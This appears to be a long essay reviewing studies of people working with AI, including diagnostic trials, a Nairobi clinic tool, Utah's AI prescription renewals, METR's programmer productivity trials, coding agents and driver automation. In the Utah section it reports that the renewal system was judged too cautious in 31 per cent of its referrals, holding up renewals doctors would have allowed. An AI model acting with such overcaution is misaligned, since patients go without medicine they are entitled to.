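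The cases described real patients and included the history, examination and laboratory results available at the first assessment. They came from a collection that had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have been trained on them. For each case, the doctors filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know who had written each answer scored every part of the grid, and the total was converted to a percentage.

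The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent when the researchers ran it three times on each case with a prompt they had refined.

Some of that lead may come from how the grid was scored. An empty box earned nothing, so a hurried doctor with the right diagnosis could score lower than a program that filled in every box. The model's score is also based on only 18 answers, and its true advantage over doctors without it could be from 2 to 30 points.

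The trial is dated, since GPT-4 is several generations old and 29 of the 50 doctors had used such models less than once a month or never. Even so, the doctors scored 76 per cent with a program that could score 92 per cent on its own. Goh and colleagues suspected that the doctors did not know how to prompt it. Others suggest that doctors cling to their first impression and dismiss correct suggestions that contradict it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

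### Making doctor and model compare answers

Some of the same researchers then changed how the doctor and the model work together. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) kept the cases and the scoring but gave GPT-4 a long set of instructions. The doctor and the model each analysed the case. The model then made a table of where they agreed and disagreed, commented on every diagnosis, and invited the doctor to discuss it.

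Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the model's opinion before giving their own, and 43 gave theirs first and could revise it afterwards. The score for doctors without AI comes from the first answers of those 43.

| | Goh and colleagues (medians) | Everett and colleagues (means) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without the model | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with the model | 76% | 85% (model first), 82% (doctor first) |
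| Model alone | 92% | 87% |

Doctors who used the model nearly closed the gap with the model alone. The model alone still had the highest average, but its lead was small enough to be due to chance. The trial could not have reliably detected a difference of a few points, so a small gap may remain. Doctors clearly did better with the model than without it, but there was no sign of synergy.

Everett and colleagues credit the new way of working, since the model alone did about as well in both trials. That is probably part of the explanation, but 39 per cent of the doctors in the later trial also used generative AI every week, compared with 16 per cent in the earlier one. The procedure also told them to paste in the whole case, while the doctors in the earlier trial could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked. The 43 who went first got a second look at each case, which might have improved their answers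 a little even without a model. A trial that gave half of the doctors the ordinary chatbot and half the customised one would separate these effects.

Doctors who saw the model's opinion before giving their own scored almost 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the grid that would affect a patient, than doctors who gave theirs first. This is surprising because designers often want the doctor to commit first, so that the model's answer does not sway them.

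One reason may be that the doctor's answer influenced the model's, which was supposed to be an independent opinion. Everett and colleagues compared the two lists of diagnoses in a sample of 58 cases. The model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when the doctor went first, compared with 3 per cent when the model went first.

This makes correlation neglect, the mistake that the radiologists made with chest X-rays, more dangerous. A doctor may take the model's agreement as independent confirmation when the model is repeating the doctor's own list. Of the doctors who went first, 97 per cent said that the model's recommendations made them more confident. An easy remedy is to get the model's opinion in a separate session, before giving it the doctor's.

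The discussion did more good than harm overall. Doctors who went first scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 36 per cent of cases after consulting the model, and lower in 8 per cent.

### Patients, and the facts someone has to gather

The doctors in both trials had a summary that another clinician had prepared, and they could tell which parts mattered. Someone asking a chatbot about their own symptoms has neither advantage. Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues ran a randomised trial of language models as medical assistants for the general public (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). The models were accurate on the medical scenarios by themselves, but this accuracy did not carry over to the people who used them.

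Sumant Ranji, a doctor who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, concludes from this and related research that patients should not currently use public language models for diagnosis or for deciding how urgently they need care (*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*). He argues that making a diagnosis from unstructured and incomplete information is a core clinical skill, and that human clinicians are still better at real triage. This is good advice for a patient who can easily see a doctor. For someone who would otherwise search the web or do nothing, a model might still be an improvement, even if it performs far worse than it does on written cases.

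Ranji's point about incomplete information also applies to the trials with doctors. Written cases favour the model because someone has already examined the patient, ordered tests and decided what to include in the summary. Goh and colleagues made their cases harder by removing terms that give the diagnosis away. For example, they replaced "livedo reticularis" with a description of a purple, red, lacy rash. But a clinician still had to notice the rash and decide to record it. Goh and colleagues warn that their result does not justify letting a model diagnose patients without a doctor.

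The objection is a good reason not to expect 92 per cent from a model that deals with patients directly. It does not explain why doctors gained so little from GPT-4, because they and the model had the same facts. If anything, written cases make synergy harder to find, because the doctor has no information to add that the model lacks. In a clinic, a doctor can press on an abdomen or notice that a patient is hiding something, and tell the model.

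Some models can gather facts by asking questions. Google DeepMind's AMIE, introduced in January 2024, did better than primary care doctors on 30 of 32 measures of a diagnostic conversation. *Beyond autonomy*, an article arguing for AI teammates over AI doctors, stresses that AMIE did so in text, with unlimited time and no real patients. AMIE's result therefore weakens the objection as it applies to taking a history, but not as it applies to physical examination.

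### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has used the language model GPT-4o with real patients on a large scale. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship and often has no senior colleague to ask. A tool called AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda arrived at the design. In an early version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. The later version runs by itself whenever the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who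 must acknowledge it before going on but can leave the decision unchanged.

Penda tried checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but this was often too late, because the clinician had already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also had to relax its standard for how much missing medical history triggered a red alert, because meeting the original standard would have required clinicians to change their record-keeping too drastically.

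In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits and had independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, grade the records of 5,666 of them. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

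The study's main weakness is that the graders saw only the records. AI Consult reads the same records and flags missing information, so it would reduce the errors graders could find even if it only made clinicians write more. History-taking errors fell most, by 32 per cent, and these are the errors where it is hardest to tell whether a clinician failed to ask a question or just didn't record the answer. The evidence from patients was weaker. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, and chance could explain the difference.

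A second trial therefore used patients' health as its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0 per cent of those whose clinical officer did not.

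Those percentages are slightly worse with the tool, but the patients in the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and only 401 without it. After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, though this difference could be due to chance. The true effect is probably between 13 fewer failures and one more for every 1,000 patients. So few treatments failed in either group that even a very good tool could have prevented only a small number of failures.

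The records improved again. An expert panel was clearly more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. The tool made no detectable difference to how often feverish patients got the right antibiotic treatment, or to the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. It cost about 4 US cents a patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

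The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, and the clinicians' responses suggest that underreliance was one reason why the tool did not do more. The panel judged about 92 per cent of the alerts entirely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent, and the panel thought their choice was unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. They underrelied on the advice even though the design made the alerts impossible to overlook.

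In the first month of Penda's earlier rollout, in 2025, clinicians who saw the alerts left almost as many serious problems uncorrected as clinicians whose alerts Penda had hidden. Managers then coached the clinicians using the alerts, showed each one how they ranked against their colleagues, and had respected peers explain real cases in which an alert had helped. Clinicians began acting on more of the alerts, and the alerts reduced errors more. Agweyu and colleagues added none of these measures because they wanted to see how the tool worked in routine use. Their result may therefore understate how much the tool can help a clinic that keeps coaching its staff.

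Clinicians may also have learned from the tool. During the first study, the share of visits in which their initial entry triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that practice improved. Some of the fall could have come from clinicians learning what to write to avoid alerts, and some from Penda adjusting the alerts during the first month. Neither study tested the clinicians after they stopped using the tool, so its lasting effect on their ability is unknown.

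Neither study tested GPT-4o alone, and it is hard to see how one could, since someone has to examine the patient and the model receives only what the clinician writes down. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh when she listened to an infant's chest. She says she would have missed it on any other day, and credits AI Consult with helping her. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

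### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Renewing a prescription needs much less of this. A doctor has already examined the patient, made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, so most of the facts are on file. Renewals are therefore a natural place to try an autonomous service, and the company Doctronic launched one in Utah in January 2026.

The patient proves their identity and names the drug. The system checks the earlier prescription and asks about side effects and changes in health. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the request to a doctor. It cannot start a new treatment or change a dose. The list of eligible drugs originally had 191 common ones, including psychiatric drugs and contraceptives but no controlled substances. State and federal law do not allow a program to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has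 signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Most of the service's autonomy is still planned. In the first phase, a doctor has to approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the system sends renewals itself and the company checks 10 per cent of them. In the third, the company checks a random sample. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* reported in October 2026 that doctors were still approving every renewal.

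Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor, and the doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31 per cent of these referrals.

Out of every 100 requests, then, the system would have renewed about six or seven that a doctor wanted to know more about, and held up about nine that a doctor would have let through. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can tune the system to approve more. Unless the system also gets better at telling the two kinds of request apart, it would then hold up fewer that a doctor would have let through, but renew more that a doctor would want to know more about.

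The company also reports a better figure, that at least one of two doctors approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. But the second doctor looked only at cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the extra review could only raise the figure. The doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. Agreement with doctors also does not directly measure whether patients come to harm or go without their medicine, which is what matters. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

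In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the programme immediately, complaining that nobody had consulted it. The board also objected to the idea itself, arguing that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. A renewal request gives a doctor a chance to ask whether the patient should still be taking the drug, and a system that can only repeat the prescription or refer the patient may miss that chance. The state addresses this risk by limiting the number of renewals, after which the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

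The state kept the programme but made it stricter. It removed butalbital and flecainide from the list of drugs. Doctronic could originally have moved to the second phase after 250 renewals in total, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of drugs now needs 250 of its own, and the office must approve the move. This is an improvement, but 250 renewals is still a small sample for detecting rare harms. If none of them caused serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. The original agreement ran until October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision from the office.

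Utah has gone further with another company, Nolla Health. Since 5 October 2026, its app has diagnosed acne from photographs of the patient's face and issued first-time prescriptions, choosing from eight creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a doctor reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, a doctor reviews them weekly, after the app has sent them. From then on, a doctor checks at least 10 per cent once a month.

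Every prescription will carry a clinician's name, although no clinician will have written it. The licensing board was involved earlier this time, and a doctor it chooses will oversee the reviews. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Utah says it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. That is sensible, but it means the state will learn first about the cases where a doctor's judgement matters least.

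## Programming with assistants and with autonomous agents

Programmers can choose between the two designs every day, often in the same editor and with the same language model. An *assistant* helps while the person writes. The original GitHub Copilot proposed the next piece of code, and the programmer pressed Tab to accept it or kept typing. Other assistants have a chat panel for questions and longer requests. An *agent* takes on a whole task, such as fixing a reported bug. It searches the project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests, responds to errors, and returns a finished change.

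According to an Ars Technica article that SoylentNews reposted, OpenAI's agent Codex runs in an isolated environment linked to the programmer's code and can carry out several tasks in parallel. It can also propose a *pull request*, a set of changes that somebody reviews before they become part of the project.

With an assistant, the programmer sees each suggestion next to the surrounding code and decides immediately whether to use it. The programmer has already chosen the program's structure, so a bad suggestion is usually easy to spot and quick to reject. With an agent, the programmer writes instructions and later sees the changed lines. In between, the agent makes many small choices, such as which existing function to reuse and what should happen if a file is missing. The programmer can watch the commands as they run, interrupt, or answer a question, but anyone running four agents at once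 will miss most of this.

### Experienced developers with early-2025 tools

The best-known trial of these tools is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do their normal work on open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

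The developers listed 246 real tasks, mostly bug reports and new features, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Cursor is an editor that contains both a chat assistant and an agent, so the trial tested a mixture of the two designs.

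Earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which can go up without anyone getting more done. Here the developers defined each task before the coin toss, and the researchers compared the time it took, including corrections after review:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers had predicted that AI would reduce task time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39 and 38 per cent, respectively.

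The developers were good at estimating which tasks would take longest, so they seem to have misjudged only AI's effect on their work. They lost the most time on the tasks they knew best. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

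Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown: the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability, its lack of information about unwritten conventions, and the developers' excessive optimism about the AI. The optimism matters most for the choice of design. The developers could leave the AI off, so it could not have slowed them down much if they had known when it would hinder them.

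Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. Reducing effort is a form of support, and a developer might reasonably accept working more slowly if the work is less tiring, but these developers did not know they were working more slowly.

In preliminary tests on several of the same projects, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or important tests. They therefore scored low on producing work that a maintainer would accept. Almost any improvement over people working alone would have counted as synergy, but on average people using AI did no better.

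### Why the follow-up is hard to interpret

Those tools are now several generations old. METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its results. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, but the true figure could be between 38 per cent less and 9 per cent more. For the new recruits, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

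Many developers now used agents and did not want to do half of their work without them. Some refused to take part in the experiment, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of it. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them but cuts the other four to half an hour each. Across all ten, AI saves 6 hours out of 20, or 30 per cent. If the developer submits only the six tasks that AI doesn't help with, the experiment will show no saving.

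Pay also fell, from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from working without AI. Some developers did other work while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR (2026) thinks the true time saving is probably larger than measured, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates the overall speedup at 6 per cent in the raw data and about 20 per cent under assumptions that deliberately favour AI.

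There may also be an opposite bias, one that overstates the benefit of AI. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If months of using agents had made developers slower at programming without AI, that loss would appear in the experiment as a benefit of AI. The Polish colonoscopy researchers suspected the same problem in trials in their field. METR's data cannot show whether its developers had become slower in this way.

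Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the first trial showed how wrong people's own estimates can be. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people with AI are tempted to do tasks that are quick but unimportant, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a plain chart would have served. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

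The same gap appears inside AI companies. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In informal polls, employees had put their own speedup as high as twelvefold. METR gave those answers very little weight, partly because one person's speedup does not carry over to a whole company. Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

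### Learning a new library with an assistant

The developers in METR's trials mostly knew their projects well, whereas Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers learning an unfamiliar tool. They recruited 52 people who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors.

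The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the group without it, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. It probably understates the time saved, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. Some people in the AI group lost their time advantage by spending up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

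Quiz scores differed most on finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

Results within the AI group were sharply split, which the group's average does not show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
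|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

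The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 33 per cent, and the twelve in the last three averaged 69 per cent, about the same as people who had no AI. The two people with the highest average let the assistant write the code and then spent a few more minutes finding out how it worked, so letting the assistant write the code did not by itself prevent learning. Using the assistant to fix code was the slowest approach, and the people who did so learned the least.

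These groups are very small, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes this point and describes other trials with similar patterns. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later performance without AI, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

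The pattern is therefore more consistent across studies than the average effect, which changes direction. It also fits the experience of Go players, who learned from programs they could question. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to be worse for learning than the chat assistant they tested, because users need to ask an agent fewer questions and have less to think about. They did not test an agent, and they gave the quiz right after the tasks, so it did not measure how much participants remembered later.

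### How much agents can do alone

METR's best-known measure of agents is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a given chance of success. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours, although METR warned that measurements at that length are noisy. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's time horizon at four hours if it has to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Naam also cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models now available.

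Agents do much worse on the work people actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report of November 2026 covers tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents. In October, agents completed without help 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Naam calculates that they reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and that the equivalent task length at Google was about nine minutes.

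Part of this gap comes from the benchmark. Its tasks must have answers that a program can grade, which excludes much of the messiness of real work. Its task lengths are based on how long generally skilled programmers take, and someone who knows the particular field may be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's figure for success without help may also be too low, because researchers who expect to correct an agent along the way may give it vaguer instructions than they would if they meant it to work alone. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible tasks, but nobody knows exactly how large that correction should be.

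The success rates are also rising quickly. In March they had been 23 and 13 per cent for the two lengths of task. They vary a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run models for users.

METR has also compared agents with people on one real project, an online contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors put in about $2,500 worth of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed. METR let six models work alone, starting from a version people had already improved many times. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The apparent gains of two older models disappeared when METR checked them carefully. The project's maintainer thought about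 70 per cent of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but found many unoriginal.

### More code, and more to review

Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) provides the best evidence from ordinary companies. It compares firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all, using records from about 700 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

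| | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (could be chance) | +30% |
| Saved changes to code | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (could be chance) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | no significant change | no significant change |

Agents led to much more code than assistants did, but not to a detectable rise in finished work. The data are compatible with an increase in finished work of up to 12 per cent, which many companies would welcome, but that is well short of the 30 per cent increase in code. The finished tasks do not seem to have become larger either.

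Much of the extra code was held up in review. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that after firms adopted agents, pull requests took 49 per cent longer to merge, the share that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, and reviewers left 35 per cent more comments on each request. The share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14 per cent.

The increase in rejected requests suggests that the code reaching reviewers got worse, though reviewers may also have become stricter with code they knew a machine had written. It does not show that the code they merged was worse. Reviewers may have kept the quality up, in which case the extra time was well spent. Firms that adopted agents early may also have differed in other ways from those that waited. The data end before the newest agents came out.

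### Stepping in during a run

A programmer can correct an agent while it is working instead of waiting for the finished pull request. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need a lot of steering on complex tasks.

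That is probably true, but the figure does not show how much the steering helped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give an agent 100 long tasks. It completes 20 without help and 25 after somebody steps in, and fails at the other 55. If all 25 would otherwise have failed, intervention more than doubled the success rate. But the agent might have recovered by itself in some of those 25, and some of the 55 failures might have succeeded if nobody had interfered.

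Comparing the success rates of runs with and without intervention would also be misleading, because people step in mostly when a run is going badly. A fair test would randomly decide, each time a programmer was about to correct the agent, whether the agent received the correction. Reviewers would then grade the result without knowing whether it had.

Without such a test, the best guide to whether an intervention will help is whether the person is adding information or overruling a decision. In METR's first trial, developers complained that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of their project. A programmer who tells an agent that some customers still depend on an old file format gives it a fact it could not have found in the code, which should nearly always help. Overruling the agent's choice of algorithm is riskier, because it improves the result only if the person is right more often than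 the agent when the two disagree. Centaur players had the same problem with their engines.

At OpenAI, the people who intervene are experts on the systems they work on, and the agents still fail at most long tasks when left alone, so intervention most likely does more good than harm. Anthropic's researchers likewise told METR that their work advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. As agents improve, correcting their technical choices will become less useful sooner than telling them what people want.

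### Whether reviewing is still augmentation

A programmer who only reviews an agent's finished work is in the same position as Nirenburg's editor, who corrects Google Translate's output afterwards. But code review can also go back and forth, with the reviewer objecting to the design, the agent revising it, and the reviewer looking again. If those objections change the program, the person is still taking part in the task, and the system is augmenting them. If the reviewer approves the code only because the tests passed, the agent has done the whole task.

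Programmers reviewed each other's code long before agents existed, but the author of that code already understood it. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the first person to understand it, and perhaps the only one. Careful review therefore takes longer, and skipping that care is more dangerous. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that seems complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct.

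A reviewer is useful only if they know something that the agent's own checks do not cover. Most importantly, they need to know what the change is supposed to achieve, including any unwritten requirements. Code can pass every test and still solve the wrong problem, much as OpenAI's Lean code for the Navier-Stokes problem was valid but did not match the paper. The reviewer also needs to know the rest of the project well enough to see what the change might break.

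Passing tests are weaker evidence that code is correct if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. If the agent misunderstood the task, the same misunderstanding is likely to be in both. A reviewer who counts the tests as independent confirmation is making the same mistake as the radiologists, correlation neglect. A second AI that reviews the code may miss the same errors as the first, especially if it is the same model. In the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, AI agents already left 23 per cent of all review comments, although people still did most of the reviewing.

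The reviewer also has to find errors in unfamiliar code, the skill in which the AI group in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind. Someone who learns a library by pasting in an assistant's code will be poorly prepared to review an agent's use of it. The developers in METR's first trial would make excellent reviewers of their own projects, but they learned those projects over years of writing most of the code by hand.

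Even an excellent reviewer has limited time. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. If understanding the results took a third as long as producing them, reviewing would fill the researchers' entire day. Researchers presumably skim or skip much of the agents' work. That is sensible for a chart that someone will look at once, but not for code that other programs will depend on for years. Reading closely also gets harder as the agents improve and most of their work is fine, a problem familiar to people who supervise partly automated cars.

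## Driver assistance and driverless cars

Cars differ widely in how much of the driving they automate. *Automatic emergency braking* leaves all the driving to a person and brakes only when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. *Partial automation*, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls the speed for long stretches while the driver watches the road, ready to take over at any moment. A driverless car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, has nobody at the wheel, and its passengers don't need to know how to drive.

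The engineering body SAE International has a scale for how much of the driving a car does itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, explains the scale in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Partial automation is Level 2. At Level 3, which is very rare, the driver does not have to watch constantly but must take over when the car signals. Waymo's cars are Level 4, so they drive without supervision under certain conditions, such as within particular cities. Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere, does not exist yet.

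Emergency braking and partial automation both augment a driver. With emergency braking, the person drives while the machine monitors for mistakes, and partial automation reverses these roles.

### Bainbridge's ironies

People are bad at supervising a car that drives itself, for reasons that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out long before anyone could buy one. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators with the rest, which is usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

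An operator who takes over needs skill, and skill fades without use. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while beginners overshoot and correct. After months of only watching, a former expert may perform like a beginner, and must take over when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand and had skills that later operators would not have.

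The operator also needs to know what is going on. People who ran plants manually came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for this and must act on very little information.

The third difficulty is attention. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can signal a problem, but somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

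All three difficulties get worse as the machine gets better. An operator whose system fails once a year has neither the regular practice nor the good reason to watch that daily failures would provide. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training.

She based the paper's argument on other people's experiments, some of which favoured automation. In a cockpit simulator, an autopilot improved overall control, although manual control was better for a simple task. Pilots in another study said they planned further ahead in an emergency when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed them to think. A machine that takes over part of the work seems to help most when a trained person has too much to do, but a driver on a quiet freeway has too little to do.

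Bainbridge's remedies are also easier to apply in a factory than in a car. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. If shutting the process down is easy and cheap, she thought the machine should do it automatically. If a failure can do serious harm within seconds, the machine must respond by itself, and if it cannot be made to do so reliably, the plant should not be built. A car in the middle lane of a freeway cannot safely just stop, and its driver may have only seconds to react.

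### Google's highway assistant

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, came close to building a partly automated car. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the test that changed its plans. In autumn 2012 the team lent Lexus cars with its software to Google employees from outside the project. The employees drove to the freeway and merged themselves, then settled into a lane and switched the system on. The team told them the technology was at an early stage and they had to watch the road constantly. They signed forms promising to do so, and knew that a camera was filming them.

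Fortune (2016) reports, citing the project's director, Chris Urmson, that 140 employees took part in the tests. They liked the car a great deal. One woman found that she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after her commute. A Porsche owner who had called the project stupid did not want to give the car back afterwards, and told Urmson he had learned that he was a terrible driver.

But the employees did not keep watching the road. While his car was travelling at 65 miles an hour, one turned round to look in the back seat for his laptop to charge his phone. The team concluded that people trust a technology very quickly once they see it working, and then find it hard to switch between relaxing and driving.

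Google's team considered ways of keeping drivers engaged. It knew of a study by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute in which drivers needed between five and eight seconds to regain control safely. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 480 to 760 feet in that time. In a US government study, some people took as long as 17 seconds. Even a driver who reacts quickly may not understand the situation well enough to do the right thing. Google decided to build cars that needed no human driver, partly because of these problems and partly because such cars could carry people who are unable to drive.

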